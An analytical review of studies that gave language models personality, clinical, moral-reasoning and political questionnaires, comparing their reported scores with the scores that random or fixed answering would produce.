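The best-known alarming result comes from *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?* (Xingxuan Li and colleagues, 2022), which gave three models a personality questionnaire called the Short Dark Triad. It has nine items each for Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative outlook), narcissism and psychopathy. Respondents rate items such as "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and each trait score is the average across its nine items. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL, which had further training to follow instructions.

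Li and colleagues pooled results from 7,863 people and called a score abnormal if it was more than one SD above the human mean. On a normal curve, about one person in six would have an abnormal score. The last two rows are calculated.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean (SD) | 2.96 (0.65) | 2.97 (0.61) | 2.09 (0.63) |
| Abnormal above | 3.61 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
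| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| InstructGPT | 3.60 | 3.43 | 2.39 |
| Uniform responder, mean (SD) | 3.00 (0.47) | 3.00 (0.47) | 3.00 (0.47) |
| Always "slightly agree" | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.56 |

The paper's main finding, that all three models scored above the human average on all three traits, is true, but choosing answers uniformly at random also gives above-average scores on all three. On psychopathy, the mean random score is at about the 93rd percentile of people, and a single randomly answered questionnaire lands in the abnormal range about 72% of the time. GPT-3's psychopathy score, which gave the paper its title, is 0.84 above the human mean, slightly less than the 0.91 expected from random answering.

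GPT-3's Big Five scores don't add much support. They ranged from 2.93 to 3.30, all close to the midpoint. Li and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 scored lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness and higher on neuroticism than the other two models, and that this pattern fits earlier research on psychopathy. Random answers would produce the same pattern, because the other two models scored on the socially desirable side of the midpoint.

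None of this means that GPT-3 was answering at random. Li and colleagues asked about each statement with the five options in all 120 possible orders, three times per order, which gives 3,240 answers per trait. The average of that many uniformly random answers would have a standard error of only 0.025, so GPT-3's 3.13 on Machiavellianism is a tiny but real departure from chance. They also found that changing the order of the options produced conflicting answers only 5% of the time, whereas two independent random answers would differ 80% of the time and fall on opposite sides of the neutral option 32% of the time. On two wellbeing questionnaires, GPT-3 scored 21.3 and 10.0, well below the chance means of 32 and 20. A fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't explain both these low scores and the slightly above-chance Machiavellianism score, because all the items on all three scales are forward-keyed.

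So GPT-3 was probably responding to something in the prompts, but we can't tell what from its dark-trait scores. The study used every option order as a precaution, but this means that a model that always chose the first option listed would choose each of the five equally often and score exactly 3.00 on every trait, which counts as abnormal for psychopathy.

FLAN-T5-XXL's high scores look more like a tendency to agree with any statement. The Machiavellianism items are all forward-keyed, while three of the nine narcissism items and two of the nine psychopathy items are reverse-keyed. If this tendency fully explained the model's 3.93 on Machiavellianism, it would also produce 3.31 on narcissism and 3.52 on psychopathy. The model's actual narcissism score was close to that, at 3.36, but its psychopathy score was only 3.10, so it did disagree with some of the nastier statements. The scoring may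 also have inflated agreement, since Li and colleagues counted an answer as "agree" when a model just repeated the statement.

The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is more reliable. InstructGPT scored 0.54 lower on psychopathy even though it agreed more with the Machiavellianism items, whereas response bias alone would have pushed both scores in the same direction. Its psychopathy score of 2.39 was within the normal human range and clearly below chance. This result counts in favour of the instruction training, but a headline about dark personalities obscures it. We can't tell from the scores whether InstructGPT was more Machiavellian than GPT-3 or only more inclined to agree.

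Averages of independent random answers are close to normally distributed, which weakens Li and colleagues' further argument that the trait scores were reliable because they followed a normal distribution across the different option orders.

Their last experiment trained a smaller FLAN-T5 model on 4,312 favourable answers to Big Five questions. Its scores fell from 3.97 to 2.64 on Machiavellianism, from 3.67 to 2.89 on narcissism and from 3.56 to 2.26 on psychopathy. If the whole fall in Machiavellianism came from the model agreeing less with statements in general, that shift would also account for a little over half of the falls in the other two traits. The rest looks like a real change in how the model answered particular statements.

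Later writers repeated the result without comparing it to chance. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) describes the three models as scoring high on all the dark traits, although InstructGPT's psychopathy score was unremarkable.

Newer models mostly scored lower. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), nearly all the models scored below the human norm on Machiavellianism and at or below it on psychopathy. However, one GPT model scored just above both human means on a day when it had adopted a negative persona. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Mixtral scored below the human average, while other models' answers varied widely from item to item.

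A low psychopathy score is better evidence than a high one here, because only about 2% of random questionnaires would score below the human mean of 2.09. But it doesn't prove good character, because a model that answered "disagree" to everything would score 1.00 on Machiavellianism, 2.33 on narcissism and 1.89 on psychopathy, all below the human averages.

### Dark scores that rise with honesty

Peereboom and colleagues compared people and models on two questionnaires. One was the HEXACO-60, a personality test with a scale for honesty and humility. The other was the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, whose 42 items are rated from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). They recruited a representative British sample of 401 people and kept the 365 who passed an attention check and took at least six minutes. They also collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three models,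 GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, at temperatures between 0 and 1.

| Dark trait | People, mean (SD) | GPT-3.5, mean (SD) | GPT-4, mean (SD) | Correlation with honesty-humility, people | Same correlation, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 1.92 (0.81) | 1.68 (1.66) | 1.02 (0.18) | −0.57 | +0.41 |
| Grandiose entitlement | 1.70 (0.82) | 1.69 (1.67) | 1.04 (0.23) | −0.50 | +0.41 |
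| Sadistic cruelty | 1.15 (0.36) | 1.68 (1.66) | 1.01 (0.18) | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Entitlement rage | 1.68 (0.79) | 1.70 (1.67) | 1.07 (0.29) | −0.37 | +0.41 |

Uniform random answering would give 3.5 on every trait. On sadistic cruelty, that is more than six human SDs above the human mean, so a random responder would look extremely sadistic. GPT-3.5's means are far below 3.5, so random answering can't explain its scores.

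Peereboom and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. They warn that someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the model is unsafe.

The SDs suggest a more ordinary explanation. On a scale from 1 to 6, the largest possible SD for a mean of 1.68 is 1.71, and GPT-3.5's was 1.66. An SD that close to the maximum means that nearly every run scored at one end of the scale or the other. About one run in seven must have answered "very much like me" to almost everything, and the rest "not at all like me" (calculated). This would also explain why the four means are almost identical, although human means vary from trait to trait. The typical run scored lower on these traits than the average person, and a minority of extreme runs raised the mean.

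The result for entitlement rage is even weaker. The two means differ by only 0.02, far too little for a comparison of means to detect with samples this size. The significance test compared ranks instead, so its result probably reflects the unusual shape of GPT-3.5's distribution.

Dark traits go with low honesty in people, but the GPT-3.5 runs with the highest dark scores also tended to have higher honesty scores, by roughly 0.4 of a point if the runs split in the way described above. It is hard to see what trait could make someone more honest, more humble and more sadistic. The model may sometimes have reversed the six-point scale, but the averages aren't enough to confirm that.

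GPT-4's correlations had the expected negative sign, though most were weaker than in people. Peereboom and colleagues warn that even this doesn't prove the questionnaires work. Their factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, found no sensible structure in the models' answers. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first group of items on the HEXACO-60 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Response bias produces such groups because it moves all the reverse-keyed scores in the same direction. The models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire didn't meet the basic requirements for factor analysis.

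The models may still have stable tendencies despite this result. Factor analysis, like Cronbach's alpha, needs respondents who differ consistently from one another, and reruns of one model may not. GPT-4's averages contain information that the factor analysis misses. GPT-4 scored 4.63 out of 5 on honesty-humility, and because that scale has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, giving the same answer to every item could not produce that score.

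### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (December 2025) treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients. They told the then-current versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the researcher was the therapist, asked about their "early years" and fears, and reassured them in a therapist's language. Then they gave the models more than twenty clinical and personality questionnaires. Claude refused to play the client.

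All three participating models met the human cutoffs for several disorders, and Gemini's profiles were the most severe. Grok and Gemini also described their training as a kind of traumatic childhood. Khadangi and colleagues called the pattern "synthetic psychopathology" and argued that it went beyond role-play, but they did not claim that the models were conscious.

Several of the scores are close to what a model could get by ignoring the content of the questions. Four configurations scored exactly 7 on the GAD-7, the total for answering "several days" to every item. On a 16-item worry questionnaire with a chance mean of 48, one configuration of each model scored within two points of that mean. On a 50-item autism questionnaire, where random answers average 25 with an SD of 3.5, Grok scored about 25 and ChatGPT scored 31, one point below the cutoff.

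Other scores are very unlikely to come from random answering. Gemini's 38 on the autism questionnaire would come up about once in 6,500 random attempts. ChatGPT once scored 80, the maximum, on the worry questionnaire. Giving the top answer to every item would have produced only 60, because five items are reverse-keyed. To reach 80, the model had to agree with the worried statements and reject the calm ones.

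The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers presented a questionnaire. When they pasted in the whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and gave answers indicating few or no symptoms. But Gemini scored 16 and 19 on the GAD-7 when given the whole questionnaire, both in the severe range.

Khadangi and colleagues added controlled experiments in a 2026 revision, including one that tested the GAD-7. They ran 100 sessions and varied only the interviewer's style, with 25 sessions for each. The chance row is calculated rather than measured.

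| Interviewer's manner | Mean GAD-7 score | Moderate or severe (10+) | Severe (15+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% | 32% |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% | 40% |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform responder | 10.5 | 63% | 9% |

One of the sessions in the fourth group produced no score because the model declined every item.

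On its own, an average of 13.1 would be less impressive than it sounds, because most random respondents also score in the moderate range or above. It is still too high for chance, since the average of 25 random questionnaires would have a standard error of about 0.6. The drop to zero is much stronger evidence against random answering, because random scores wouldn't depend on how the interviewer behaves. But it also counts against treating the score as a property of the model. The same products scored in the no-anxiety range with one interviewer style and in the moderate or severe range when the interviewer became warmer, and they correctly identified the test in every session.

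Khadangi and colleagues interpret the scores more cautiously in the revision. They state that the human severity bands have no diagnostic meaning for models, and they use "synthetic psychopathology" only as a label for a pattern of output. Their main claim now concerns the models' stories rather than the questionnaires. Themes of training, evaluation and constraint appeared in the first answers of fresh conversations, and kept appearing when the researchers forbade the usual vocabulary or replaced therapy with a performance review. They conclude that the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves through these themes, and that the interviewer's manner determines whether the language is emotional or technical.

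The GAD-7 results don't distinguish between that account and ordinary role-play. A model would give the same scores if it were only playing an anxious client when the interviewer was a sympathetic therapist, and a software product when the interviewer was detached. Khadangi and colleagues mark this experiment as consistent with both explanations in their comparison.

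## The Defining Issues Test: a moral reasoning score equal to chance and to that of a school pupil

The Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974, measures how people reason about moral dilemmas. It is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in six stages. People think about punishment and their own interests in the first two stages, and about approval, rules and social order in the middle two. In the last two, which Kohlberg called postconventional, they appeal to principles such as fairness and individual rights. Random answers to the test score about as high as those of a senior high school pupil.

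### Scoring and the chance baseline

Each dilemma is a short story. In the best-known one, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. The respondent decides what Heinz should do, rates the importance of 12 considerations, and then ranks the four most important. Most of the considerations each represent one of Kohlberg's stages, but the respondent isn't told which.

The main result, the P-score, counts only the principled statements, which are those from stages 5 and 6. A principled statement earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, and the P-score is ten times the total. Someone whose only principled choices are the first and third scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

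A uniform responder on this test picks four of the 12 statements at random and ranks them in random order. If three of the 12 are principled, each rank has a 3/12 chance of holding one, so the expected score is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12 = 25. With four principled statements, it is 33.33. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses three dilemmas with three principled statements and six with four, so its average baseline is 30.56.

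They reported these baselines but not how far random scores spread around them. If a share $p$ of the statements is principled, the variance for one rank is $p(1-p)$. The ranks aren't independent, because a principled statement in first place leaves fewer for the other places, so each pair of ranks has a covariance of $-p(1-p)/11$. Weighting the ranks by their points gives

$$\text{variance}=100\,p(1-p)\left(30-\frac{70}{11}\right),$$

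where 30 is the sum of the squared points and 70 is twice the sum of their pairwise products. The SD is about 21 for a dilemma with three principled statements and 23 for one with four. For the average of all nine dilemmas it is 7.4.

About 95% of random completions therefore score between 16 and 45. Tanmay and colleagues cite human averages of around 20 for junior high school pupils, 30 for senior high school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. A single random completion could match any of these averages except that of graduate students, and about 12% of random completions would score 40 or more.

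### GPT-3's habit of picking by position

Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models, all since superseded, on five of the six original dilemmas and four new ones they wrote. They presented each dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the 12 statements with all six orders of the three possible decisions.

GPT-3 averaged 29.84 on the Defining Issues Test, within one point of chance. Without the Prisoner dilemma, it scored 31.20, when chance is 31.25 (calculated). Compared with human averages alone, its overall score would suggest that it reasoned about morality like a senior high school pupil. Tanmay and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever stage they represented. Models show similar position biases when they answer surveys.

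Shuffling the statements brings the average score of a model with such a habit to chance level. Suppose a model always ranks the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, in that order, on a dilemma with three principled statements. It scores 60 on every rerun if the principled statements are in positions 1, 5 and 8, and 0 if they are in positions 2, 4 and 6. With shuffling, each statement is equally likely to appear in any position, so the average over many orders approaches 25.

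However, the 48 versions include only eight statement orders, and a model that picks purely by position would give the same ranking in all six versions that share an order. If the eight orders were effectively random, such a model's average score over the nine dilemmas would have a standard error of about 2.6, compared with 1.1 for 48 independent random completions. GPT-3's score is consistent with both picking by position and answering at random.

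A better human norm wouldn't have revealed that the score was equal to chance, because norms only show where a score ranks among people who read the questions. *Moral reasoning development*, by Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, bases its norms for a newer version of the test on 73,740 people, but even norms that large have this limit.

Young people tend to prefer the statements about personal interests or rules, which pushes their scores below chance. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports an average P-score of 23.0 among ninth graders who passed the test's checks for careless answering, which is below the chance mean of 28.3 for the five original dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used. A score of 20, well below chance, can therefore be better evidence that someone read the statements than a score of 30, which is close to chance.

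The DIT also checks for random answering by comparing a respondent's ratings with their rankings. The answers are inconsistent if the respondent ranks one statement first but rates several others as more important. Rest and colleagues set the cutoff for the newer version partly by testing it on answer sheets filled in from a table of random numbers. But GPT-3 couldn't produce a coherent answer to the full set of questions, so Tanmay and colleagues asked it only for a decision and its top four statements. Without ratings, they couldn't use this check on GPT-3.

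They concluded that GPT-3 was incapable of moral reasoning. The score isn't enough to establish this, because a model that can't follow the instructions would also score at chance, even if it could do better with an easier format.

### Scores on individual dilemmas

The other six models scored well above chance. GPT-4 had the highest average, 55.68, and was the only one in the range for graduate students. Tanmay and colleagues placed the remaining five at the level of average adults or college students.

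A follow-up paper, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), gives separate scores for each dilemma. These are the English scores.

| Dilemma | Chance mean | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz: steal a drug for a dying wife? | 25 | 45.74 | 46.47 | 64.00 |
| Newspaper: stop a controversial student paper? | 25 | 53.33 | 47.67 | 87.14 |
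| Prisoner: report an escaped convict who now lives well? | 25 | 20.83 | 17.23 | 30.65 |
| Student: occupy a building in protest at a war? | 33.33 | 55.83 | 52.75 | 56.52 |
| Webster: hire a minority applicant despite local prejudice? | 33.33 | 22.13 | 28.06 | 39.75 |
| Timmy (new): attend a wedding or fix an urgent bug? | 33.33 | 71.04 | 67.78 | 67.78 |
| Rajesh (new): hide meat-eating to rent a house? | 33.33 | 61.46 | 68.57 | 41.22 |
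| Monica (new): give a friend undeserved first authorship? | 33.33 | 45.96 | 60.26 | 63.81 |
| Auroria (new): share technology with a poor neighbour? | 33.33 | 56.52 | 51.28 | 50.29 |
| All nine | 30.56 | 48.09 | 48.90 | 55.68 |

The 2023 paper states that no model beat chance on two of the nine dilemmas. These appear to be Prisoner and Webster, where all the models did poorly. GPT-4's averages on both are slightly above chance, but by less than two standard errors, even if all 48 answers are treated as independent.

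ChatGPT's score on Webster is 11 points below chance, which is more than three standard errors on the same assumption. This suggests that it favoured other kinds of statement rather than picking at random. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the models favoured statements about personal interests on Webster and statements about social norms on Prisoner.

The table is also some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the test. On the five original dilemmas, ChatGPT averages 39.6, Llama2-Chat 38.4 and GPT-4 55.6. On the four new ones, which can't have been in the training data in this form, the same models average 58.7, 62.0 and 55.8 (calculated). The higher chance baseline for the new dilemmas explains only five points of the difference. The new statements may be easier to sort by vocabulary, since some mention "conscience and moral values" while others are about a bonus or a promotion.

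This matters for the comparison with people, because the human averages come from the original test. If we count only the original dilemmas, GPT-4 still scores in the graduate range, but ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat score just below the range for average adults.

### Near-chance scores in Hindi and Swahili

Khandelwal and colleagues also translated the dilemmas into Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. GPT-4's average score stayed above 42 in every language. ChatGPT's fell to 25.63 in Hindi, a score they described as no better than random.

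That figure counts a missing Prisoner score as zero. Over the eight dilemmas with scores, the average is 28.83, compared with a chance mean of 31.25 (calculated). Five of the eight scores are exact multiples of ten, which would be rare if each were an average of 48 answers. ChatGPT probably gave only a few usable answers per dilemma in Hindi, too few to distinguish a weak preference from chance.

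Llama2-Chat's Swahili average of 30.25 is almost exactly at chance, but its scores on individual dilemmas ranged from 10.77 on Webster to 56.00 on Auroria. Khandelwal and colleagues found that its Swahili choices concentrated on statements about maintaining social norms. A score near chance can therefore come from preferences that cancel out, so it doesn't prove that a model ignored the statements.

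### Shorter tests and newer models

A score moderately above chance may mean little if it comes from a single short test. Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT a simplified DIT with 24 questions, each with one principled option out of three. ChatGPT chose the principled option 11 times, for a score of 45.83. Han placed this score at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates and suggested that ChatGPT's moral reasoning might be comparable to theirs. Random answers to this version would score 33.3 on average, with an SD of 9.6, and about one random respondent in seven would score at least as high as ChatGPT (calculated).

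Han's follow-up gives better evidence that ChatGPT used the content. ChatGPT first advised reporting the escaped prisoner. Han then had it draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and apply them to the dilemma, and it advised against reporting him. The change shows that the text affected the answer, though ChatGPT may only have been giving the answer the instruction implied.

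The current version of the test, the DIT-2, has five dilemmas. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports P-scores for seven chatbots, from 18 for ChatGPT-3.5 to 72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven scores are even, which is consistent with each model taking the test once, because one point on five dilemmas is worth 2 on the final scale. If each DIT-2 dilemma has three or four principled statements, like the original ones, random completions have a mean score between 25 and 33 and an SD of about 10. They would almost never reach Claude's 72, but between 3% and 17% of them would score at least 44, the score of both ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o.

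The same study reports typical graduate-level scores of 38.5 to 42.3, whereas Tanmay and colleagues cite 53 to 63. A score of 44 is therefore above graduate level by the study's figures, but near the average adult's score by those Tanmay and colleagues cite.

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the DIT-2 to four chatbots ten times each in August 2025. Claude 4 averaged 63.0, Claude 4.1 57.6, ChatGPT-4o 59.4 and ChatGPT-5 63.8. The standard deviations across the repeated runs were between 1.1 and 2.9, much smaller than random answering would produce. Han and Chua don't report comparing the scores with chance or shuffling the statements. If the order was fixed, a chatbot that always chose statements in the same positions could also get steady scores.

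However, their other results make both random answering and a habit of choosing statements by position unlikely. They also scored the statements about personal interests and about social norms, and for each model these two averages and the average moral reasoning score add up to exactly 100. The DIT includes other statements that count towards none of these scores. Some are lofty but meaningless, and the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes them as a way to detect people trying to fake a high score. Unless the scores were rescaled, the totals of 100 mean that no model ranked any of the uncounted statements in its top four in any of the 40 completed tests. Even if each dilemma had only one such statement, a random responder would leave them all out of its top four in a single test only about 13% of the time.

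### What a score above chance shows about moral reasoning

When the statements are shuffled enough, an average well above chance means that the model's choices depend on the statements' content. GPT-4 achieved such an average in 2023, and the newer models probably would too. This shows that they can recognise principled considerations in a list and tend to prefer them.

The DIT supplies the list of considerations, so it doesn't test whether a model can find the morally relevant features itself. MINT Research's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that did test this. Models generally did better than non-expert people on standard moral stories. When the experimenters buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

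Rest and colleagues defend the multiple-choice format by arguing that people can't reliably explain how they reach moral judgments. They support the test with evidence that people's scores rise with education and are linked to behaviour and views on public policy. That evidence doesn't carry over to a model's score, since a preference for principled statements may have different causes and consequences in a model. The meaning of the score is disputed even for people. Scores correlate with political attitudes, and critics have argued that the test measures liberalism, although Rest and colleagues found that scores predicted views on civil liberties even after accounting for political identity and religious belief.

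Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They had 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, answer six dilemmas in their own words, and used other language models to assign each answer to a Kohlberg stage. 86% of the answers were at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people, and the average stage barely changed between dilemmas.

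That uniformity is weak evidence for their view, because someone who always reasoned from principles would produce it too. Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices classed as lower-stage. This mismatch is more troubling, but Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons for a choice, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from different stages. Across models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated.

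Their method also needs its own chance baseline, because the models doing the scoring might assign a high stage to any polished answer that mentions rights and dignity. Pairing each answer with the wrong dilemma and scoring it again could test this. If the stages stayed as high, the scores would mostly reflect writing style.

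## Political orientation tests: base models placed at the centre

In a political orientation test, people say whether they agree with a series of political statements, and their answers are used to place them on a political spectrum. One of the best known, the Political Compass Test, has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

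Researchers usually compare personality scores with a human average, but political scores with zero, the centre of the political map. Zero is also the expected score for random answering on the Political Compass Test, so a model that answers at random appears centrist.

The test's owners don't publish the scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. In the reconstructed formula, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. When every answer is equally likely, the scores have an SD of about 2.0 on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. For an average of ten runs, the SDs fall to 0.63 and 0.39 (calculated).

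### Five base models and a random respondent

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave each of 11 political tests ten times to each of 24 chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini that are now obsolete. He presented the test statements one at a time, each between an opening and a closing phrase drawn at random from two lists. GPT-3.5 then matched the model's reply to one of the test's answer options. Rozado used the same procedure on five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and added a "fake model" that chose its answers at random.

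The base models scored very close to the political centre, but on the four tests with two-axis maps they were mostly indistinguishable from the random respondent. Their central scores may therefore reflect random answering, and don't establish that models start out neutral and become left-wing through chat training. Rozado calls the base-model results suggestive but inconclusive because of the quality of the replies.

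| | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave no valid answer | 11% | 42% |
| Agreement between Rozado's coding and GPT-3.5's | 93% (κ = 0.91) | 56% (κ = 0.41) |
| Median coefficient of variation between runs | 6.7% | 18.3% |

When a reply was invalid, Rozado repeated the question up to ten times. Many base-model scores therefore rest on the replies that happened to look like answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa between GPT-3.5 and a human reader was 0.41, and GPT-3.5 often recorded an answer that the human didn't find in the text. Such errors would tend to pull scores towards the centre even if the model had expressed an opinion.

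The coefficient of variation is the weakest of the three signs. It is the SD as a percentage of the mean, so it depends on where the scale's zero is. If 20 five-option questions are scored from 0 to 100, random answers have a mean of 50 and an SD of 7.9, for a coefficient of 16%. If the same answers are scored from −50 to +50, the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined. Rozado's tests include both kinds of scale, so there is no single chance value to compare 18% with.

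### Two kinds of central score

Rozado points out that respondents can get a central score either by holding views on both sides that cancel out or by being consistently moderate. The invented example below has six economic statements, with each answer scored −2 (strongly left), −1, +1 or +2 (strongly right).

| Statement about | Consistently moderate, both runs | Strong opposed views, both runs | Random, run 1 | Random, run 2 |
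|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Trade | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Welfare | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Unions | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Public ownership | −1 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Regulation | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| **Total** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average distance from zero** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

All four totals are zero. The distance of the answers from zero picks out the moderate respondent, but it doesn't separate strong opposed views from noise. A second run does that. The respondent with strong views gives the same answers again, while the random one lands on the same side for only three of the six statements, as we'd expect from coin flips. (A model with a fixed habit would also repeat itself, so the order of the options should change between runs.)

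Rozado judged that the base models' answers cancelled out, while DepolarizingGPT was moderate throughout. He made DepolarizingGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 14,293 passages, including material from a think tank that tries to integrate left-wing and right-wing perspectives. Two similar models, one trained on left-wing writing and the other on right-wing writing, shifted in the intended directions. The tests can therefore detect a change in a model's political content, at least when the model can answer them.

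Debevc and colleagues measured both kinds of centre directly. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open chat models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording and format. For each model, they counted how often its most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options and how often it pointed in a given political direction. Random answering would give 50% on both measures.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose a "strongly" option for nearly 80% of statements, but its answers pointed libertarian-left exactly half the time. Its direction stayed at 50% even when the researchers told it to answer as a committed partisan of a particular quadrant. A person with strong but mixed views should be able to play that part, so the model's answers look like noise. By contrast, when the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, its share of strong answers fell from about 60% to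 under 30%. Its answers still leaned libertarian-left about as often as before on social questions, and only somewhat less often on economic ones.

### Chat models and the score of zero

The chat models Rozado tested were not answering at random. Cohen's *d* in the table is the mean's distance from zero divided by the SD between models. By convention, a value beyond 0.8 is large.

| Test and axis | Mean of 24 chat models | SD between models | Cohen's *d* |
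|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, economic | −3.69 | 1.74 | −2.13 |
| Political Compass Test, social | −4.19 | 1.63 | −2.57 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz, left–right | −3.19 | 1.57 | −2.03 |
| Political Coordinates Test, left–right | −11.43 | 10.68 | −1.07 |
| Eysenck Political Test, social democrat–conservative | −11.68 | 7.24 | −1.61 |

If all 24 models had answered the Political Compass Test at random, the standard errors of their overall averages would have been about 0.13 and 0.08 (calculated), so random answering could not plausibly have produced averages near −4. The Nolan Test, however, classified most of the same models as centrist.

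The significance tests behind these figures compared the models with zero, or with 50 on tests scored from 0 to 100, rather than with Rozado's random respondent. The choice makes little difference where random answers score close to zero, as they do here. It would matter on a quiz whose options aren't symmetrical. If each question offered four policies scored −2, −1, 0 and +1, random answers would average −0.5 per question, and with enough runs a test against zero would find a significant left-wing lean in them. The choice matters most for small effects. On the Nolan Test's personal-freedom axis, the chat models averaged 57 against a midpoint of 50, and how to read that gap depends on what random answers score.

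Debevc and colleagues warn that there is no reason to treat the test's centre, a score of zero, as the average opinion of any actual public.

### Why a preference for one option is not random choice

Rozado argues that a bias towards one option's label or position is unlikely to have distorted the results, because different tests order their answers differently and because choosing at random gives a score near the centre. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, but the second is not, because a model that favours one option isn't choosing at random.

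In the reconstructed scoring of the Political Compass Test, agreement counts as left-wing for nine economic statements and right-wing for nine, so the effects of always giving the same answer cancel out on the economic axis. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12. By the keying formula, a constant answer therefore has 44% of the effect it would have if all 43 were keyed the same way. Debevc and colleagues calculate that always choosing "strongly disagree" moves the social score 4.36 points from the centre. A model that did this for half the statements and answered the rest at random would score 2.2 points from the centre on average.

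Rozado's chat models averaged −4.19 on the social axis, so a fixed preference could in principle account for that whole score, but not for their −3.69 on the economic axis. Later studies have mostly addressed this problem by changing the order of the options. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports scores of −8.38 and −8.10 for GPT-4.1 after averaging over two orders. Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of labels and options, and their larger models still leaned libertarian-left.

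Base models' scores may reflect one repeated answer rather than political views. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) avoided invalid replies by taking the permitted answer with the highest probability. The base versions of Llama 3 did not land at the centre. The 8B model scored −0.62 on economics and −4.62 on social questions, and the 70B model scored −0.49 and −4.31. Both results are close to those from giving the same extreme answer to every question, which would score zero on economics and 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. The match could be a coincidence, but the scores should not be read as libertarian convictions without checking the raw answers, which would settle the question.

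### The spinning-arrow dispute

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues did not force a choice, the most compliant of their ten models failed to choose a single option for about a quarter of the statements, and several models never chose one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 presented arguments for both sides, a position the test has no way to record.

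Röttger and colleagues then tried ten near-identical wordings of the question on two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. They concluded that such tests may be more like spinning arrows than reliable instruments.

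Rozado replied that the results lean in the same direction across repeated runs, models and tests. Röttger and colleagues' own data support him. Both models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, which a random responder would do about once in a million attempts (calculated). A random responder would also give contradictory answers to practically all 62 statements across the ten wordings.

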